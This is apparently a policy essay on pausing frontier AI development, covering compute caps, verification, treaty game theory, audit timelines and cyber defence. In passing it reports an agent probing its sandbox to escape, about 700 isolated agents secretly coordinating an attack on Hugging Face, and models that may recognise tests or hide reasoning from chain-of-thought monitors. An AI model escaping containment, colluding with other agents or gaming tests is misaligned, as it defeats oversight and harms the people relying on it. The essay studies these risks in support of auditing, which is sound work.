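An error of 6% would matter more under a complete halt than under a cap. Suppose the error means six percentage points of a company's total compute. Under a cap of 15%, a cheating company could then use 21% for capability research. In Gan's progress equation, speed rises with the square root of research compute, so the company would move 18% faster than the cap allows. The cap would keep most of its effect, because the company would still move at only 57% of its speed at the original 64%. Under a complete halt, the same six points would let the company continue at almost a third of its original speed.

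A halt may be easier to check because, if all compute has to serve customers, nobody needs to sort safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify compliance with this rule if the government imposes harsh penalties.

Penalties matter for the disclosures too. Larsen and Dean would start by putting them in the safety frameworks that companies publish under California's SB 53, then move them as soon as possible to financial filings or another channel with real liability. Executives could still lie, and employees could deceive their leadership. But a chief executive and board who are liable for the figures would probably want to check them thoroughly themselves.

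Few means of checking or enforcing a pause exist yet. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators monitor such figures. Until they do, the public has to rely on the company's own reporting. Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that California has passed a bill, SB 813, under which the state would certify independent verifiers by 2028, which is late for a pause that starts in 2027. Stan also reports that METR used $400,000 worth of tokens in its inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI, the company under investigation, paid for the credits.

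### What counts as capability research

An auditor can count chip-hours fairly objectively, but deciding what they were used for takes judgement. For example, research into why a model ignores instructions may make the model both safer and more useful.

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three tests for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers must slow AI progress substantially. The definition must still work when companies adjust or relabel their projects to avoid it, and it must be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to apply it.

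Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would easily pass all three tests. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because they want companies to spend the remaining compute on safety and to keep selling access to models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do. They accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect definition. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress, but they ignore activities that use very little compute.

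Larsen and Dean likewise count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety. This closes many loopholes, but under a cap, safety research that counts as capability research has to compete for the same small share of compute, and a company that wants to stay competitive may cut it first.

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capability research, because companies know far more about their research than the regulator does and most projects probably mix the two. It suggests instead requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and to publish the code and results. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with all its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. The auditor would then mainly have to check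 that the company had published its work.

But if researchers have to publish everything, they may be unable to use the company's best models and production code in their experiments, and safety research on older systems is less relevant. The group would allow some exceptions to publication, such as code that reveals a model's design. It would start by giving this research 5% of compute, low enough that it would do little harm if all of it went to capability research. The share could later rise to 25%. The group's projections assume that safety research on that scale would still help capabilities as much as an extra 5% of compute for capability research. If the official limit on capability research is also 5%, this spillover would double the effective compute for it.

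Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that compute limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they are "fairly easy to game". Leicht would combine them with safety standards that companies must meet before going further and limits on the speed of progress. The AI Futures Project also wants auditors to test companies' internal models. If capabilities rise much faster than the reported compute can explain, either the reports are wrong or the company has found better methods, and a regulator would want to know about either.

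### What holds a voluntary pause in place

No law requires the pauses that companies have announced so far. Amodei lists Anthropic's measures under the heading "Voluntary Actions", and Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, as a "voluntary framework". Three new versions of the policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, which shows how quickly a company can change a rule it wrote for itself. These revisions did not necessarily weaken the commitments, and Anthropic publishes every version with the changes marked so that outsiders can see them.

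Reputation gives a company some reason to keep its promises, and audits strengthen that reason by making broken promises visible. Larsen and Dean hope that trusted disclosures could start a "race to the top", in which companies slow down further as evidence of danger grows.

Competition makes a pause harder to maintain. The AI Futures Project compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Because the game repeats, players can cooperate step by step, each continuing only as long as the other does. The group considers such an arrangement very fragile, since one frontier company dropping out could lead all the others to resume racing.

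AI companies could promise each other to slow down, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The four named plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

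The plaintiffs' case rests largely on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published the essay calling on the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed. The plaintiffs say this amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says private agreements between powerful companies are a dangerous way to control AI safety.

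Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting the work.

A company can safely decide on its own to delay a training run, as Anthropic did. Whatever the merits of the case, the legal risk grows when a company promises to stop if its competitors stop. That is the most useful kind of promise because it would protect the company from competitors who carry on. Without a waiver or a law, cautious lawyers will steer companies towards separate promises, which competition undermines most.

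### How long an agreement between states can last

Two states have no common court to enforce a pause, and a government can do much more than a company to hide what it is doing. The AI Futures Project expects that an international agreement would need checks built into the hardware or attached to it, such as devices that monitor the data passing between chips. The two sides would also have to agree on who the auditors are.

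Tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert (David (in Somerville), 2026). Better tools would let the data centres run again, which would make a treaty much easier to accept.

Gan asks how much checking an agreement needs and how long two rivals would go on paying for it. In the model, two countries have stopped capability research but continue safety research, and each can secretly start again. Their choices have these payoffs:

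| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A country that pauses gets** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **A country that advances gets** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

A country's payoff is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe multiplied by the value it would get if there were none, minus its costs. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth 4, split equally if neither gets ahead. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing costs 0.2 and developing AI costs 0.8. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

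Without monitoring, this is another prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and get 1.0.

Monitoring changes this by giving the honest country a chance to react. If it discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets the 1.0 of an open race instead of 3.2. A country is better off complying if

*chance of discovery × 1.0 + chance of escaping discovery × 3.2 ≤ 2.5*

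The chance of discovery in time must therefore be at least 32%. What "in time" means depends on the response window. For cheating by the country that is behind, Gan sets this equal to the follower's catch-up time, 12 months at the start of the pause. If monitoring would uncover cheating at a rate of *m* times a month, the condition becomes

*m ≥ 0.383 / response window in months*

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, and *m* can be at most 0.056. The two conditions can both hold only if the response window is at least 6.9 months.

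But the window shrinks during a joint pause because both countries keep adding chips. In Gan's example, it falls to 6.9 months by month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause. By month 24, each country would lose 1.8 by deterring cheating, which is more than the agreement is worth to it.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
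| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months instead of every 6 | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never starts |

Matched safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. With monitoring at half the cost, the limit falls at month 31.8 because only about four months of the pause remain by then, too few for the follower to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

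The dates deserve little trust. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and the monitoring cost is only illustrative. The example also assumes a very weak follower. If China's compute lets its own research run at about a third of the leader's speed, as the figures in the previous section suggest, interpolating between Gan's results puts the end of cooperation at about month 6.

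Gan also runs the model with the risks of the underlying scenario, in which an open race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At first, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join such a race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. After six months of safety research, the risk of a race falls enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

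Deterrence works only if both governments calculate as the model assumes. If a country cheats anyway, it has a 68% chance of getting away with it at the minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence. Cutting that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 they gain.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security. Inspectors who see enough of a data centre to rule out training may also learn things that help an adversary. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems as auditors, since the parties can wipe the systems' memories after an inspection.

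In every version of the example where an agreement can start, the time available to respond shrinks as compute grows. This general result is more robust than any of the dates. Gan suggests cheaper monitoring, faster responses, a detection standard that tightens over time, or an earlier restart. The five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan is longer than any period in the table, so it would need some of these remedies.

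### A treaty that limits compute

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would limit compute and could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

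A pause on training avoids part of the problem of classifying AI research. An inspector in a monitored data centre first has to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one, which is easier than deciding whether an experiment serves safety or capabilities.

Finding the chips may be the hardest part of checking a pause. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips through the supply chain, which only a few companies control. To find existing chips, they would combine sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers. They reject voluntary registration because each side would assume that the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would need continuous physical access until chips with tamper-resistant monitoring were available.

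A limit on the size of a training run weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a permitted run of 10^24 operations would achieve what now takes about 2.4 × 10^26, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. Magic's cheap pretraining run would already have been small enough to be permitted. The treaty therefore also prohibits research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty impossible to verify, and permitted runs may use only approved methods.

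The research ban raises the classification problem again, this time for people. Scher and colleagues think it is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Their view seems optimistic if AI agents can do much of the same research.

Under the treaty, members would respond to open violations with diplomacy and sanctions at first, and could escalate to disrupting a dangerous project by other means, presumably including force. Countries outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. These measures are stronger than the response in Gan's game, where the honest country can only restart its own research. If these measures are credible, they make cheating less attractive and reduce the monitoring needed.

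But the treaty allows existing chips to remain, so a country that broke out of it could move quickly. Scher and colleagues concede that dismantling the chips and their supply chain would be safer, since rebuilding might take a decade or more. They leave the chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, and because they think a stricter treaty would be harder to agree on. In Gan's model, a treaty that stopped compute from growing would also stop the response window from shrinking.

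Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but they saw no political will for it. They warned that limits on training would no longer be enough once AI could automate much of AI research. Governments would then also have to control how people run existing models, which requires more invasive inspections. If METR is right that AI already accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, a treaty signed now would probably need those inspections from the start.

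## What independent auditors can do in the time

Inspectors can confirm that a company has stopped training without knowing whether its existing models are dangerous. To find out, someone has to test the models and question the people who build them. Outside groups have done this often enough to show roughly how long it takes. Most of the cases from 2025 and 2026 involve METR, the British government's AISI, its American counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and Apollo Research, a safety group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models.

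### From access to repairs

The auditors and the company must first agree on what the auditors may see. Anthropic promised on 12 September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR had begun to get such access by 15 October, 33 days later. A new auditor would probably need longer, since METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year. Access can come faster after an incident. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines the attack on Hugging Face, investigators arrived at OpenAI 16 days after the last events they studied.

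Tests of what a model can do are usually short. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the durations that companies and testers have published. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. METR had seven days with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It got access to GPT-5 four weeks before the release that August and tested it for three weeks. Testing time has not grown as models have become stronger. In early 2026, CAISI had one week to test Claude Opus 4.6 and AISI had three working days.

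Auditors need longer to examine how a model behaves and whether the company's safeguards work, because this means reading transcripts, talking to staff and trying to get past the safeguards. METR lists two tests of the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Each took three weeks and found new weaknesses. After the attack, METR planned to spend two days on site at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, because the first sets of transcripts left questions unanswered.

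Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the model's release and, as miclchen reports, declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

Auditors can write up their findings fairly quickly. METR published its findings ten days after the last visit to OpenAI, and a week after work ended on its study of research speed at Anthropic. The audited company normally checks the text for confidential information during this time.

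Repairs are the least documented stage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the best timeline. In the report under review, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to sabotage anything important. METR received a draft on 20 August 2025 and the last version on 26 October. Both sides revised their texts several times in those 67 days, but this was only the time needed to correct a document. A company that retrains a faulty model has to have it tested again, and none of these cases shows how long that takes.

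If each step took the longer time, one team doing them in turn would need 85 days before any repairs: 33 for access, 21 for capability tests, 21 for behaviour and safeguards tests, and 10 for the write-up. If the auditors already had access and two teams tested side by side, the audit would take 31 days.

### Which audits fit into which halt

The table compares real audits with three pause lengths: Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, its six-week delay to pretraining, and the 60-to-90-day waiting period Amodei has proposed.

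| Audit | Duration | Shortest halt that would hold it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI on Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 working days | 14 days | miclchen |
| CAISI on Claude Opus 4.5 and on Opus 4.6 | 1 week each | 14 days | miclchen |
| AISI on Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 days | 14 days | miclchen |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity group, on GPT-5.5 | 8 days | 14 days | miclchen |
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 weeks | 14 days | miclchen |
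| METR on GPT-5 | 3 weeks | 6 weeks | miclchen |
| METR on agent monitoring at Anthropic and at OpenAI | 3 weeks each | 6 weeks | METR |
| METR on the Hugging Face attack, arrival to publication | 28 days | 6 weeks | METR |
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report, start to publication | 69 days | 90 days | METR |
| METR on research speed at Anthropic, start to publication | 85 days | 90 days | Bot Mutiny |

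Fourteen days is enough for the kind of test companies already allow before a release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations of serious risks, which is twice as long. Six weeks would cover that and leave about two weeks for follow-up questions. With 60 to 90 days, auditors can review a company's whole argument that its models are safe, ask for missing evidence and wait for the answers.

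However, Anthropic's six weeks come before pretraining, so auditors can't test the model that the halt delays. They can use the time to examine Anthropic's existing models, its security and its plans. A waiting period starts when there is a model to test, so 14 days after training may be more useful to an auditor than six weeks before it.

Auditors could also run short of staff. METR's study of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks of work. If every frontier company halted training at once, each would need a team of auditors to do a similar amount of work in the same few weeks.

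### Faults that need long tasks or many agents

Some faults do not show up in a short test, however well the testers work. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code) so that it could publish its work on an outside website. Earlier models had given up, and a half-hour test would have missed the new behaviour. OpenAI's newer models may act on their own for days or weeks, and checking their actions one at a time no longer shows the purpose of the whole sequence.

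If a task takes a week, testers can make two attempts in a row during a 14-day wait. They can also run many copies at once, and they have to if they are looking for a rare fault. They need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one run out of a hundred. But extra copies don't help them find a fault that builds up over time, for instance through memory that the model carries from one task to the next.

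Groups of agents are even harder to test. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Together they did things that none could have done alone, so testing one agent would have revealed little. Testing the whole group would cost about 1,200 times as much and yield only one observation.

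The attack developed in less than a week, so two weeks would have been long enough to see it in a test. But someone would have had to think of putting more than a thousand agents where they could find each other. Extra time helps only if auditors use it to try setups like that.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with roughly an employee's access, avoids much of the delay at the start. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that such evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about those models and speak directly to staff.

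Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking the models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. METR followed in October with six employees, who have desks and computers at Anthropic and can use its internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). SecureBio is also an evaluator, and Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. The rest of the industry may follow, since signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

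The case for placing auditors inside the company is that testing the finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do harm inside the company long before release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. And much of the risk depends on how the company monitors and restricts its models, which nobody can test from outside.

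The public sees less than the evaluators do because Anthropic can require evaluators to leave out information that would help attackers or is commercially sensitive, such as details of its compute and training. METR kept the right to say when something has been left out and whether its conclusions depend on it. In 2025 the redactions were small and METR thought them reasonable, but in the study of research speed Anthropic removed most of the important evidence.

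Even so, the public can learn something from an evaluator who has read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and pointed out that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

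The auditors' independence is weaker. Anthropic pays Accenture, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in a favourable result. METR took no payment for its study at Anthropic, only free use of the models. There are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see, how they report or who funds them.

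### A fixed testing period before internal use

A rule proposed by annawang would legally reserve time for safety testing. A developer would file a model's hash with an auditor before a fixed testing period began. A legislature would set the length of that period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90 as models develop faults that take longer to find.

Any change to the weights changes the hash, so each new version has its own waiting period. Suppose the period is 30 days and a company files a version on 1 March. Its researchers may use that version from 31 March. If the company trains it further and files the improved version on 15 March, its researchers can't use the improved version until 14 April. This prevents the company from testing one model and using another, and an auditor can check by recomputing the hash.

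The rule exempts weak models, and a developer that wrongly claims an exemption pays a penalty. In an emergency the auditor can release one named version early for one purpose, such as stopping another AI that is already causing damage.

A ten-day period would give auditors about as much time as many existing pre-release tests, but they would test the model before the company's own researchers and agents start using it. Matching the 20 business days in the European code would take four weeks. A fixed period also takes some pressure off the testers, because the company gains nothing by hurrying them.

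A fixed 30-day wait guarantees only time. A developer could comply by leaving the model idle and running a few easy tests. annawang mentions an alternative, making the wait last until the developer meets some condition. That would be stricter if someone could define a meaningful condition.

### Auditing without a halt

Embedded evaluators can do much of this work while training continues, which is an argument against pausing for their sake. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) called for tests throughout development. The AI Futures Project imagines outside assessors who follow a company continuously and estimate its risk for the months ahead.

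One difficulty is that the model keeps changing. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5, and a result for one version may not hold for the next. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* stresses the other difficulty, which is that the company may already be using the model. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public for more than four months, but this did not protect anyone from what the model might do inside the company.

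Both difficulties are reasons to delay a model's use until testers have finished with that exact version, but not to stop training the next one. For audits, a waiting period would therefore achieve most of what a full halt would, and sacrifice less. A full halt would still help if there were too few auditors to keep up with every new version, which seems quite possible at the current pace.

### What extra weeks can settle

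A more serious objection is that a few more weeks would make no difference, because nobody knows how to measure the risk well enough. METR's own work gives this objection a good deal of support. Its best estimate after eleven weeks inside Anthropic was that progress had doubled in speed, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3. METR also reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

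A model that recognises a test of its behaviour can behave well for as long as the test lasts. Anthropic argued in 2025 that Opus 4 could hardly do this without revealing it in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR disagreed, because a model might learn in training to recognise tests without writing that down. METR still thought the risk was low, but partly because Opus 4 was not very capable, and that reason weakens as models become more capable.

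The companies' own evidence can be weak too. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and their framing.

Regulators will find it even harder to get a numerical estimate of risk. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month. If the risk were constant, showing with 95% confidence that it was below 1% would take about 300 company-months without a catastrophe, or more than eight years with three companies. Assessors would have to rely on argument and judgement instead, and the group expects companies to press them for favourable answers.

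But an audit can be useful without measuring the total risk, because it can find particular mistakes. At the start of its 2025 review, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had never penalised the model for writing down suspicious reasoning. Such a penalty can teach a model to hide that reasoning from monitors that read its chain of thought.

Anthropic first said that this kind of pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It also suggested steps to avoid the problem in future models. Over the whole review, the number of significant issues fell from 6 to 3 and minor ones from 17 to 9.

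METR managed to interview only one employee to check the company's answers, and it couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute. Still, it found the error by asking for evidence and waiting while the company looked for it. A few extra weeks would give auditors more time to do this.

Two later cases went similarly. After METR criticised the February 2026 report, Anthropic supplied an internal review, some monitoring results and the survey questions, which METR used for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face attack a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps in the earlier ones.

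In all three cases the developer changed a document or released more evidence. None of these audits is known to have stopped a training run or postponed a release, and some came too late to do so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later. Such a warning could delay the use of a model only if the company had to wait for the review before using it.

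## What defenders can fix in the time

Hospitals, banks and utilities that AI models could attack have repairs to make, and most of that work falls to people outside the AI companies. Some repairs take days and others take decades, so a pause of a given length helps some defenders much more than others.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

Before a software flaw stops being dangerous, someone has to find it, confirm that it is real and privately tell the people who maintain the software. They then have to write a patch, and every user has to install it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the industry convention that the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears if the patch comes sooner. Ninety days is more than twice as long as Anthropic's six-week delay.

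Writing a patch can be quick. Serious flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in open-source software (software whose code anyone can read and reuse) took two weeks on average to patch. That average presumably covers only the small minority of flaws that have been patched.

Installing a patch often takes longer than writing it. Verizon's 2024 study of data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of their critical flaws once patches were available, while mass exploitation of such flaws typically showed up after five days. These figures are older than any of the models discussed here, and attackers have probably become faster since. With two weeks to write the patch and 55 days to install it, half of users would still be exposed after 69 days. A six-week pause would be long enough to write the patch, but not for most users to install it.

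Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now wants organisations to patch within hours and to connect fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). An organisation that takes 55 days to patch has to change how it tests and approves updates to reach that speed, because working harder for a few weeks won't be enough.

Attackers, meanwhile, have mostly not needed new flaws. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combine freely available hacking software with cheap open models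 or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. A training halt would do nothing about these attacks, because the attackers already have the models they need, but organisations could stop many of them by making repairs they have put off for years.

### What early access to Mythos achieved

The best evidence of what defenders can do with extra time comes from Project Glasswing. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it was keeping from the public. Anthropic argued that other developers, perhaps including some less committed to using them safely, would soon have similar models, and that defenders should get to work before then. In June it invited about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

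The partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software in the first month. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and here the repairs went much more slowly.

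| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported or made public | Fixed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 530 (serious flaws only) | 75 | Anthropic |
| 7 June | – | 1,596 | 97 | Cloud Security Alliance |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 2,736 | 202 | VulnCheck |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 7,349 | 217 | VulnCheck |
| 30 November | – | 5,087 | 629 | EconoTimes |

The June figures come from Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The September and early November figures come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security company VulnCheck, which took them from Anthropic's public ledger. The last row comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

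The counts seem inconsistent, because fixes are very unlikely to have tripled in four weeks after rising by only 15 in the previous eight. The ledger probably lags behind the actual number of fixes, since Anthropic updates it in occasional batches. VulnCheck's search found 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed. Anthropic also says it misses some repairs because maintainers do not always announce them. The figure of 629 is therefore probably closer to the true number of fixes, but it is still only 12% of the flaws in that count.

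From early June to the end of November, the total number of fixes rose by 532, or about 21 a week. At that rate, a six-week pause would allow roughly 130 fixes, and fixing the 4,458 flaws still open on 30 November would take about four years. The true rate may be higher because some fixes are unannounced. But Anthropic's models also added about 1,500 possible flaws a week to the list between September and November, and they would keep finding more during a pause in training new models.

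The main limit on defenders is the number of people available to check and fix flaws. Several maintainers, many of them volunteers, told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. By October, Anthropic's own staff and contractors had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service sends reports that no human has reviewed to projects that agree to receive them, so the maintainers must do the checking. VulnCheck looked at 34 such reports published by curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that six were minor, and had yet to judge the other nine.

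The results were much better when Anthropic had people check the model's findings first. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated as serious. About 91% were real flaws, and 62% were both real and serious. VulnCheck doubts the more recent figure of 94% because Anthropic has since withdrawn many findings or marked them as duplicates.

The duplicates rose from 2 to about 1,700 in two months. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. That is good for users, but attackers with similar tools can find the same flaws.

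Companies that repair their own code have done far better than the volunteers. Anthropic sells a tool that scans code and suggests fixes. In the tool's first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the public ledger omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products. A few open-source projects are also large enough to keep up. The project behind Linux, the operating system that most servers run on, patched more than a thousand flaws in October, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

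VulnCheck is sceptical that all this has prevented much harm, since attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws. But the number could be low either because the flaws were of little use to attackers or because maintainers fixed them in time.

### How far the threat moved by December

While the maintainers worked through their reports, models became much better at attacking. AISI measures this ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into without human help.

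In April, the hardest cyber range any model had completed was The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, and also took over a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done (*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*).

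AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate way in. It also followed many of the recommended defences, and the NCSC reviewed its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models performed on it. The figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

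| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold out much longer.

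AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, seven months after its report on The Last Ones. In that time, the strongest models went from completing a weakly defended network in some attempts to completing a well-defended one in all of them. Designing, building and securing Zero Energy took five of those months. A real company rebuilding its network to the same standard would probably need longer, because it has old equipment and must keep operating during the work.

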